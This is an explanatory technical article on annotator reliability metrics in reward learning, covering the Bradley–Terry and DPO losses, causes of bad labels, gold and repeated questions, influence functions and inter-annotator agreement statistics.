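# Annotator reliability metrics and their use in reward learning

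## Reward learning from human comparisons and the problem of unreliable annotators

Reward learning trains an AI system on annotators' judgments of its outputs instead of on a written rule for success. The annotators may be people or other AI models. Developers use reward learning when nobody can write a rule for what makes an output good, as with a poem or a tactful refusal, but most readers can say which of two attempts they prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common stage in turning a raw language model into a chatbot. Some of the judgments are wrong, careless or beyond the annotator's knowledge. An annotator reliability metric (ARM) is a number that indicates how far to trust a given annotator's judgment.

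### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model writing two responses to the same prompt. An annotator reports which is better, and this report is called a comparison. Developers use many comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. No one reads most of these new responses, and the algorithm trains the language model toward any errors the reward model learned from the comparisons.

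The link between comparisons and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the response the annotator chose, $y_l$ for the other one, and $r$ for the reward. The margin $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model turns it into a probability:

$$P(y_w \text{ chosen over } y_l) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

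When the margin between two responses' scores is 0, the annotator is equally likely to choose either. At a margin of 2, the annotator has an 88% chance of choosing the higher-scoring response, and at a margin of 4, a 98% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every response doesn't change them.

Training runs the formula backwards. The annotators' choices are known, the rewards are not, and the reward model's parameters move so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing the log loss over all $N$ comparisons:

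$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(\Delta_i)$$

A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the model scores the chosen response 2 above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 below. The slope of the loss matters more here than its height. The slope's size, $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2, so a comparison that contradicts the model pulls on it about seven times as hard as one that agrees with it by the same amount. This is sensible when the annotator is right and the model is wrong, but a mistaken label that contradicts the model pulls just as hard.

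Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons directly, with its own log-probabilities standing in for the reward. The loss keeps its form and only the margin changes:

$$\Delta = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

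Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved the probability of the rejected one. The bracket is then $\log 4$, about 1.39, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.14. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, but it learns from the same comparisons, so annotators' mistakes still affect the trained model.

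### What the standard loss assumes

The loss indexes comparisons but not annotators, so it gives a pharmacist's verdict on a drug interaction the same weight as a guess by somebody who read neither response. *RE-PO*, a method for training on noisy labels, starts from the criticism that standard alignment methods assume all labels are equally reliable. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues make a similar point about DPO, which typically treats a pair that annotators disagreed on the same as one they all agreed on.

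Some evidence of annotators' doubt is lost before training. Annotators often grade how strongly they prefer one response to another; the scale for early versions of Anthropic's Claude had eight points and no tie. Almost everyone then reduces the grade to "chosen" and "rejected", as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, so a hesitant judgment is recorded the same way as a confident one. Outsiders can seldom tell from published work how much this matters. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methods sections gave no figures for how often annotators agreed.

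The standard loss already allows for some noise, because the Bradley–Terry model behind it assumes that annotators sometimes pick the worse response, most often when the two are close. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) includes a test of this kind of noise, using 300,000 simulated labels drawn from the model, of which 33.6% differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend that the theory predicts persisted, with a slightly looser fit, and the paper's hypothesis is that such noise averages out given enough comparisons.

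Annotator errors that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions do not average out. Suppose the true margin between responses A and B is 2, and half the comparisons come from an annotator who behaves as the model assumes and half from one who clicks at random. A wins 88% of the first half and 50% of the second, or 69% overall, and the margin that best fits 69% is 0.8. The reward model still ranks A first, but with less than half the true margin. If the random clicking falls mainly on hard prompts, the learned margins shrink mainly on those prompts.

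If the second annotator, instead of clicking at random, picks B 95% of the time because B is longer, A wins only 47% overall and the fitted margin is −0.14. This reverses the ranking, and more comparisons from the same two people would only increase statistical confidence in the wrong ranking.

### Four causes of bad labels

Some annotators are unreliable because they are careless. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* lists revenue-maximizing behavior among the reasons crowdworkers' comparisons go wrong, because a worker paid by the task earns more by clicking faster. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a label that looks like a slip. A user said that board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other activities. The annotator preferred a response that proposed board games again over one that proposed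 dancing, hiking and cooking together. A careless annotator tends to be careless on question after question, so a single reliability number per person suits carelessness better than it suits other causes of error.

Lack of knowledge is different because effort does not fix it. An annotator who cannot tell whether a medical claim is true has to judge by something else, such as fluency or confidence. *Human feedback is not gold standard* partly supports this, finding that preference scores cover most error types fairly well but under-represent factuality. The annotator may also misunderstand what the AI system did, a problem that *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* expects to grow as systems take on tasks beyond their evaluators' abilities. Knowledge also varies by subject, so if the same person is an excellent judge of recipes and a poor judge of contract law,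 an average over both will misstate their reliability on each.

The standard example of a bias shared by most annotators is a preference for longer responses. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), an account of how one team aligned its chatbot, reports that people tend to prefer longer, well-structured responses and that a reward model can learn to overrate those features at the expense of content. To correct for this, the team sorted comparisons into buckets by the difference in length between the two responses and balanced the data across them. This method corrects the dataset without ranking annotators, which is reasonable because a bias that everyone has does not distinguish one annotator from another. Replacing people with language models does not avoid the problem, since *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a notable bias toward longer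 responses among models that act as judges.

Ambiguity is a property of the question more than of the annotators. If a user asks where to go on holiday, one response may suggest shopping and another a zoo, and the prompt doesn't indicate which is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted the sources of disagreement in human-labeled datasets into ten categories and traced most disagreements to factors such as underspecified tasks and response style. It concludes that reward modeling should not treat disagreement as simple noise, since some of it reflects differences in what people want.

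### How common the problem is

Counting bad labels directly would require the right answers, which the annotators were hired to supply. Yeh and colleagues instead compared human labels with the scores of eight reward models that did well on RewardBench, a public test of such models. The labels came from Anthropic-HH, a 2022 collection of human comparisons that was the most widely used of its kind when they wrote. Each model scored both responses in every comparison, and the researchers counted how many models gave the human's choice the higher score. All eight did for 37.07% of comparisons. Only one to three did for 18.66%, and none did for 7.11%, so agreement was low or absent for just over 25% of comparisons.

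The figure is dated because it compares reward models from 2024 with labels from 2022. It was also an indirect measure. The eight models had learned from preference data, so a bias toward longer responses that they share with people would count as agreement, and a case where the person is right and the models are wrong would count as unreliability. The harmlessness data show a further distortion. Agreement was low or absent for 39% of the harmlessness pairs, compared with 21% of the helpfulness pairs. When three people relabeled a sample with "both are good" and "both are bad" among their options, they marked a significant proportion of the harmlessness pairs as both bad. The reward models could only rank one poor response above the other.

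That relabeling covered only 160 comparisons, but it is more informative about causes than the headline figure. Among the labels that all eight models contradicted and the relabelers outvoted, the researchers attributed 64% to plain mislabeling. Where the relabelers disagreed among themselves, mislabeling explained 2%, and most of the rest came from different thresholds for a good answer (37%), different criteria (29%) and highly subjective questions (28%). Distrusting an annotator makes sense when the label is a plain mistake, but in the other cases it would mostly penalize people for being given a hard question.

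A more recent paper, *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), says that Anthropic and NVIDIA report annotator consistency of only 60–70%, where coin tosses would give 50%. Agreement can be this low even when annotators behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If two such annotators compare responses with a reward margin of 1, each picks the better response 73% of the time, but they agree with each other only 61% of the time. Low agreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show that the annotators did their job badly.

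### What an annotator reliability metric is

An annotator reliability metric (ARM) is a number for how well an annotator's judgment can be expected to match its intended target, either overall or on one question. The name isn't settled, and researchers also use the terms competency, trust and expertise. Anyone using an ARM has to decide what to measure, how to estimate it and where to put it in the training objective.

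The right measure of an annotator's reliability depends on the purpose of the label. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgment, as when they apply a company's rules on tone, so the natural target is the verdict the designers would have given. They may supply evidence about a fact, so the target is the truth. Or they may have authority of their own, as representatives of the wider population. In that role, departing from the designers' view is not an error, and the only remaining target is what the annotator would prefer on reflection. The paper recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. One person could then have several ARMs, such as a high one for spotting insults and a low one for checking citations. What an annotator would prefer on reflection is the hardest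 target to determine because preferences, as Lambert points out, drift during and after labeling and depend on how the question is framed.

Researchers can estimate an annotator's reliability from gold questions, which have trusted answers, from repeated questions, or from agreement with other annotators. They can also fit reliability jointly with the reward. Gold questions cost money because someone trustworthy has to answer them first. Agreement costs almost nothing to measure when several people label the same item, but it rates annotators as reliable even when they all share the same bias.

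The most drastic way to use reliability scores in the training objective is to drop the comparisons of annotators who score badly. A milder way is to multiply each comparison's loss by a weight $w$. If a label contradicts the model by a margin of 2, setting $w = 0.5$ reduces the size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin from 0.88 to 0.44. The score can also enter the choice model, either as a factor on the margin or as the probability that the annotator reports the opposite of the truth. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) compares these two forms.

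*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring annotators on four kinds of consistency, including consistency over time and across framings, and multiplying each annotator's loss by a combined score. This score can be a weighted average or the minimum of the four. An annotator with 0.9 on three measures and 0.3 on the fourth gets 0.75 from an equal-weight average and 0.3 from the minimum, so the choice of rule can cut that person's influence by more than half. Both rules should give low scores to people who click at random, but neither would do so for someone who always picks the longer response, because those choices are perfectly consistent.

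In the workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) observe that learned rewards often put too much weight on length or agreement with the user, and too little on factual correctness. They attribute much of this to knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases, which cause annotators' feedback to differ from what they really value. Other proposals ask people only easy questions, give them an AI assistant, or rely mainly on AI feedback. Singhal and colleagues instead try to learn annotators' true preferences from the feedback they already give. They adjust the Bradley–Terry choice model to account for how well an annotator's feedback is expected to match that person's true values, and the adjustment can be used in RLHF or DPO.

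They tested it in a setting where annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback, and the resulting preference models assigned higher value to important characteristics such as factuality than models trained with existing methods did. This is evidence that the idea can work when feedback is poor, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary pipeline would gain. Later, in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated unreliable supervision with small language models and time-limited people, and concluded that refining labels matters more than preference optimization in such settings. The effort of reinterpreting bad comparisons might therefore be better spent on improving labels. Reinterpretation also requires an estimate of how well each judgment matches the annotator's true preferences, which nobody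 can observe directly.

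## Measuring reliability with test questions and repeated questions

An annotator's reliability depends on what the judgments should match. Write $z_{ki}$ for annotator $k$'s choice on comparison $i$, and $T_i$ for the choice that fits the target. Reliability for that target is the probability that the two coincide:

$$a_k(T) = P(z_{ki} = T_i)$$

Suppose a company pays a retired teacher to compare 100 pairs of replies to history questions. The teacher favors the clearer explanation and, asked again a week later, makes the same choice for 95 pairs. A historian who checks the facts agrees with the teacher on 80. The teacher's choices match the company's style guide, which puts brevity first, on only 60. The teacher's reliability is therefore about 0.95, 0.80 or 0.60, depending on the standard used. A company that wants its reward model to learn the style guide should use 0.60, although 0.95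 is the easiest to obtain.

Developers need trusted answers to check annotators against a fact, a rule or an expert, but they can compare an annotator's preferences with their earlier ones just by asking the same questions again. Developers who have neither trusted answers nor repeated questions can still estimate reliability from agreement between annotators.

### Accuracy on gold questions

Developers mix gold questions into the ordinary work without identifying them. An annotator who gets $m$ of $n$ right has an estimated accuracy of $m/n$. The method can expose carelessness, ignorance and bias, provided the set includes questions that each of these faults would cause an annotator to get wrong.

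Producing trusted answers can take a lot of work. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge computer-using AI agents, three annotators independently labeled each recorded run that passed a first filter and wrote down their reasons. Experienced researchers then settled the disagreements. The whole process, including a second check of the hard cases, took roughly 800 hours.

Because of this cost, tests tend to be short and their results rough. The Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown proportion, shows how rough. With $\hat p = m/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is:

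$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

An annotator who gets 17 of 20 test questions right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 0.64 to 0.95. For one who gets 170 of 200 right, the range is 0.79 to 0.89. A short test is therefore a poor basis for dismissing annotators. If a company keeps everyone who gets at least 16 of 20 right, it will dismiss 17% of the annotators whose true accuracy is 0.85 and keep 41% of those whose true accuracy is 0.75.

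A Beta prior improves small samples by using what the company knows about its other annotators. The Beta distribution describes a spread of accuracies with average $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and a test result updates it by simple addition:

$$\hat a_k = \frac{\alpha + m}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

If the group average is 0.80, the company might set $\alpha = 16$ and $\beta = 4$, which gives that average the weight of 20 questions.

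| Gold questions right | Raw score | 95% Wilson interval | Score with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.57–1.00 | 0.840 |
| 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.64–0.95 | 0.825 |
| 170 of 200 | 0.85 | 0.79–0.89 | 0.845 |

The newcomer with five right answers no longer outranks the veteran with 170. The same pull also keeps poor annotators' scores high at first, so someone with 2 of 5 right still scores 0.72. How strong the prior should be depends on how much annotators really differ. The values above imply that true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Raw scores on 20 questions would then have a standard deviation of about 12 points, because half of their variance would come from chance.

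### Choosing gold questions and paying for good answers

Gold questions can also change how annotators behave if their pay depends on the results. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) modeled this as a game in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The company announces a base wage and a bonus, and the annotator then chooses a level of effort that the company cannot observe. In one version, effort is the share of comparisons that the annotator reads carefully, and the annotator answers the rest by coin flip. More effort is a greater burden on the annotator. The company estimates effort from the answers to $n$ gold questions and pays the bonus if the estimate passes a threshold.

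The error of such a test would shrink exponentially as $n$ grew if effort were fixed, but annotators adjust their effort to the test. Someone almost certain to pass can relax, and a more precise test lets that person reduce their effort closer to the level needed to pass. The company therefore does worse than it would if it could see effort directly. Liu, Cai and colleagues proved that this shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, and that in the worst case no pass-or-fail bonus does better. Going from 25 gold questions to 100 cuts the shortfall by a factor of about 2.4. If pay instead rises with the average score, the shortfall is proportional to $1/n$, so the same change cuts it by a factor of 4. However, a pass mark gives the company clearer control over the level of effort.

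The model implies that gold questions should have certain answers, because a question on which thoughtful people split evenly cannot distinguish careful answers from random ones. Gold questions should also look like the rest of the work, or annotators will put effort only into the test questions. To find such questions, Liu, Cai and colleagues ran a reward model over unlabeled comparisons and chose those where its predicted preference was furthest from 50%. On most of the six preference datasets they checked, the most confident tenth of the reward model's predictions matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time.

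This way of selecting questions takes little effort, but it favors easy ones. A careful annotator who knows little medicine may pass, so the score measures care better than knowledge. A reward model that overrates length may also supply wrong answers with high confidence. The paper suggests that experts filter the candidates, which would help with wrong answers but not make the questions harder.

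Liu, Cai and colleagues then paid 90 people on the crowdwork site Prolific to pick the safer of two responses. Each person answered nine questions, two of them gold, and earned a bonus worth half the base payment for getting both gold questions right. The gold questions were ordinary comparisons for half the participants and contained an instruction, such as to select the second response, for the other half. Among people whose gold questions were ordinary comparisons, those who passed got 92.2% of the other seven questions right, and those who failed got 81.1%. Among people whose gold questions contained instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

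Both kinds of gold question therefore helped identify better annotators. The evidence that ordinary-looking gold questions work better is weak. They widened the gap between the passing and failing groups by about 4 points, but with so few people and questions, the standard error of that difference is at least 5 points. Two gold questions are too few to screen individuals, since someone clicking at random passes a quarter of the time. For real use, the paper recommends a few tens to a hundred gold questions, partly because annotators can game a small set more easily.

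### Agreement with an expert on a sample

A company can instead draw a random sample of finished comparisons and have an expert judge them independently. If the expert's choice is $e_i$, the measure is the share of matches:

$$\hat a_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[z_{ki} = e_i]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sample has the same mix of difficulty as the real work, and annotators can't spot it in advance. But the expert's errors count against the annotator. Two people who are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, agree on only 82% of comparisons.

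Differences in taste are a bigger problem. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that expert checks, the usual quality control, work poorly for preferences because careful people legitimately differ. It proposes having annotators relabel some of their own comparisons instead. Suppose careful people split 75 to 25 on a typical pair. A careful annotator then agrees with a careful expert 62.5% of the time, and a coin-flipper agrees 50% of the time. Telling them apart takes about 130 expert checks, with a 5% chance of passing the coin-flipper and a 10% chance of failing the careful annotator. If careful annotators always repeat their own choices, five repeated questions are enough, because a coin-flipper matches all five earlier answers only 3% of the time. Real annotators are less consistent than that, but the advantage of repeated questions is large.

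When the expert's judgment is the right target, it helps to have the expert judge the sample twice. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison with AI annotators. Scores from a small model trained to imitate a larger annotator had a correlation of 0.81 with the larger annotator's scores, while two passes by the larger annotator had a correlation of 0.86 with each other. The paper treats 0.86 as a ceiling. However, a model that had learned the annotator's average judgment without the noise would correlate with a single pass at $\sqrt{0.86}$, about 0.93, so the small model had more room to improve than a ceiling of 0.86 implies.

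### Repeating, rewording and reversing the question

The most systematic proposal for consistency tests comes from Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Three of their four measures use one formula, in which an annotator answers each question $x$ in a test set $X$ under two conditions, $c_1$ and $c_2$:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mathbf{1}[z_k(x,c_1) = z_k(x,c_2)]$$

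The conditions differ only in time for temporal consistency, in wording for framing consistency, and in which response comes first for order consistency. The fourth measure, cross-item consistency, is the correlation between an annotator's answers to different questions about the same value, such as several prompts about privacy. When annotators give ratings out of 100 instead of choices, two ratings within about 15 points of each other count as equal.

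Temporal consistency is the cheapest metric to add. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item, and 500 repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000. That gives 100 repeats per annotator, so an observed consistency rate of 0.85 has an uncertainty range of 0.77 to 0.91. With the paper's minimum of 15–20 repeats, the range is as wide as it is with 20 gold questions.

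Framing tests take more skill to write, because the new wording must not change the meaning of the question. "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" make a valid pair. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" do not, because the second question adds a criterion.

Besides the weighted average and the minimum, the paper offers a hierarchy for combining the four measures, which checks temporal consistency first and framing consistency second. Each rule has a drawback:

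- **Average:** the measures have different scales. A random clicker scores about 0.5 on the three agreement rates and 0 on the correlation, so an equal-weight average is 0.375, a generous score for no information. Rescaling each agreement rate to $2C_k - 1$ would put chance at zero.
- **Minimum:** this punishes bad luck. Someone whose true rate is 0.9 on all three agreement measures, with 20 questions for each, will have a lowest observed rate of about 0.84 on average.
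- **Hierarchy:** this suits diagnosis better than weighting, because it identifies which kind of failure came first but does not by itself produce a number.

AI annotators can be asked the same question many times at low cost. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan asked AI judges each question 50 times and found that their verdicts flipped 14% of the time on average. On 28% of questions, they flipped more than 20% of the time. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts helped, but the gains shrank as more verdicts were added.

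Repeated questions alone can mislead, because a judge that leans toward the first response can give the same verdict every time. Only reversing the order of the responses reveals this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared fourteen AI judges. On a chatbot benchmark called MT-Bench, the small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it also changed its verdict most often when the two responses swapped places, after 18.9% of swaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly lower repeat reliability of 0.977 and changed its verdict after only 3.5% of swaps.

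A judge that approves every response is also perfectly repeatable and useless for training. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, address this by measuring how far repeated verdicts separate one response from another. An AI judge decides $K$ times whether each of several responses meets a given criterion. If $\phi$ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same response, then the share of the variation in average verdicts that comes from real differences between responses is:

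$$\rho_K = \frac{K\phi}{1+(K-1)\phi}$$

With $\phi = 0.3$, this share is 0.30 for single verdicts and 0.68 for averages of five. A single round of verdicts can't be used to estimate $\phi$, because the judge's noise can't be separated from real differences. Yin and colleagues had only a few responses per prompt, so they put a Beta prior on $\phi$ that favors low values, which means a high score requires clear evidence. The models they trained stopped improving once they used about five verdicts per response.

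### What an inconsistent answer can mean

Low consistency does not always call for the same remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response, with examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies out of 100:

- **Non-attitude:** the annotator has no preference and answers because the task demands it. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Such ratings carry no information, and the paper recommends excluding them or giving them less weight.
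- **Constructed preference:** the annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. This carries some information, and a better question would get more.
- **Measurement artifact:** the task or the annotator's attention failed. A reply that merely repeated the user's prompt got 47 and 1. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
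- **Genuine preference:** the answer reflects the annotator's values, although it may still waver. Developers should train on it and treat differences between people as real.

The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where one annotator's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These shares describe only a small set of cases chosen for their inconsistency. The classification also relied on the researchers' view of whether anyone could hold a preference about the content, so all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges predictably became non-attitudes. The examples do suggest keeping greetings out of repeat tests, which would otherwise mark down annotators for lacking a view that hardly anyone has.

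Wording had large effects in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where someone rated two versions of the same request, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Annotators' demographics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a company would have to measure it directly.

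Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. This result uses a different measure, which divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance in random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy problems from severe ones would score as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtering improves the reward model.

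### Consistent and wrong

An annotator who always picks the longer response has perfect repeat agreement, but if the longer response is better in only 60% of comparisons, their accuracy is 0.60. An annotator who is right 90% of the time and makes random errors has a repeat agreement of only 0.82. Ranking the two by repeat agreement would therefore put the less accurate annotator first.

Consistency does limit how accurate an annotator can be. If repeated answers agree at a rate $C$ of at least 0.5, and the annotator doesn't remember the first answer when giving the second, then:

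$$a \le \frac{1+\sqrt{2C-1}}{2}$$

A repeat agreement of 0.6 rules out any accuracy above 0.72, whatever the target. A repeat agreement of 1 rules out nothing.

The same problem arises when annotators interpret the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both can apply their interpretation with perfect consistency, so discovering the difference requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

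Tuning an AI judge for consistency can make it less accurate. Yin and colleagues tested greedy decoding, in which a model always outputs its most probable next token. Greedy decoding made the judge's verdicts more stable, but agreement with human experts was more than 15% lower than when the judge reasoned at high effort.

Gold questions can catch an annotator who prefers longer responses, but only if the shorter response is correct often enough. Such an annotator scores about 50% if the shorter response is correct on half of the questions, but passes easily if the longer one is nearly always correct.

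### Tracing harm to individual labels

Gold questions and repeats test an annotator on a few items and extend the result to the rest. Influence functions work on the training labels themselves. They estimate how a model's performance on a small trusted set would change if one training label counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models. For a labeled comparison $d_i$, the influence on the trusted-set loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is:

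$$I(d_i) = -\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

The last factor, $\nabla \ell_i$, is the gradient of the loss on that one comparison. The matrix $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the trained model, and $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$ is the shift in the model's parameters caused by giving the comparison a little more weight. Multiplying this shift by the trusted set's gradient gives the change in loss on the trusted set. A positive result means the label makes the model worse on that set.

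Computing $H^{-1}$ exactly is infeasible for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression took about 11 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds.

Two tests of the method used 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH. The first flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses, and the second flipped 4.17% to favor flattering ones. The trusted set contained comparisons where the preferred response was concise in the first test and free of flattery in the second. The method rated a flipped label as more harmful than an unflipped one 80% of the time in the length test and 71% in the flattery test, compared with 50% for guessing and about 60% for other scoring methods.

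They also looked for errors in the original data. Of the 100 labels with the most harmful scores, reviewers judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. In a random 100, they judged 13 wrong. The scores are therefore good for choosing which labels to recheck, but deleting all 100 would have removed 38 good labels.

The method worked with as few as 50 trusted comparisons. These have to resemble the training data, since a trusted set from another dataset lowered the length result from 80% to 62%. They also have to reflect the target users' preferences, because a label that hurts performance on a set favoring concise answers may be correct for users who want detail.

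Influence scores apply to labels, but a company that records who gave each label could average the scores by annotator to get an ARM. The scores could also help annotators improve. In a simulation, Min and colleagues used them to adjust how a non-expert weighed qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and the non-expert's agreement with a simulated expert rose by 15.8%. The simulation assumed that both annotators saw the same qualities in each response and differed only in how they weighed them, so it does not cover a non-expert who cannot tell whether a response is correct.

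## Estimating reliability from how annotators agree with one another

A company with no trusted answers can still estimate how reliable its annotators are if several of them judge the same comparisons. Careful annotators tend to agree because they are looking for the same right answer, while someone who clicks at random agrees with each of the others about half the time.

### What agreement statistics measure

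Raw agreement, $A_{jk}$, is the share of items to which annotators $j$ and $k$ give the same label. Some of this agreement is luck, especially when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E}$$

Here $E$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. Krippendorff's alpha has the same form for unordered categories, but its $E$ is based on all annotators' pooled labels. Alpha also works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, so it suits crowdsourced data, where each person labels only part of the set. On a rating scale, it can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. Both statistics are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

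Shuffling the order of the responses makes $E$ about 0.5 for comparisons, so kappa is about $2A - 1$. Two independent annotators who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of comparisons, which gives a kappa of 0.64. A common convention in content analysis treats data scoring below 0.667 as too unreliable to use, so it would reject this pair's labels despite their accuracy. If the same two people flag harmful responses in a set where 95% are harmless, they still agree 82% of the time, but kappa falls to 0.25. Both mostly answer "harmless", so they would agree on 76% of items by chance.

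Kappa and alpha thus depend on the mix of items as well as on the annotators. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that these metrics also don't show which annotators are more accurate. An agreement rate of 0.74 could come from two annotators with accuracies of about 0.85, from a pair with 0.9 and 0.8, or from a perfect annotator and one who is right 74% of the time. Scoring each annotator by their average agreement with the others only partly solves this. For three annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the averages are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.64, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 6.

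A dataset with low agreement can still be useful. Passonneau and Carpenter had crowdworkers label the senses of 45 words in context, with up to 25 labels per sentence. Trained annotators had agreed poorly on some of these words, but a statistical model of each crowdworker's errors assigned most sentences a sense with high confidence. The labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach.

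### From pairwise agreement to individual accuracy

Three annotators are enough to recover individual accuracies. Suppose that annotator $k$ is right with probability $a_k$ whichever response is better, and that annotators err independently of one another. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A_{jk} = a_j a_k + (1-a_j)(1-a_k)$$

This rearranges to:

$$2A_{jk} - 1 = (2a_j - 1)(2a_k - 1)$$

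The quantity $2a-1$ is 0 for a coin-flipper and 1 for a perfect annotator. Three annotators provide three such equations with three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that involve annotator 1 and dividing by the third gives:

$$(2a_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of comparisons, Ana and Cal on 66%, and Ben and Cal on 62%. The values of $2A-1$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For Ana, $0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, whose square root is 0.8, so Ana's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for Ben and 0.7 for Cal.

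Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, solved these equations and added confidence intervals. By their formulas, the standard error of Ana's score is about 0.08 if the three share 100 comparisons and 0.025 if they share 1,000. Testing her on 100 gold questions would give a standard error of 0.03. In this example, about seven shared comparisons add as much precision as one gold question, although the company can also use the shared comparisons for training.

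The estimate is fragile when colleagues are close to chance, because the calculation then divides by a small number. With 100 shared comparisons, sampling error could easily lower Ben and Cal's agreement from 0.62 to 0.57, which would raise Ana's estimated accuracy to an impossible 1.02. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020), which applies the three-way calculation to automatic labeling rules, gives an error bound that grows with the inverse fifth power of the smallest distance from chance. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, reduce the problem by scoring each annotator against the two colleagues whose agreement with each other is furthest from chance. They assume that the two answers are equally common, which is true of comparisons if the responses are shuffled.

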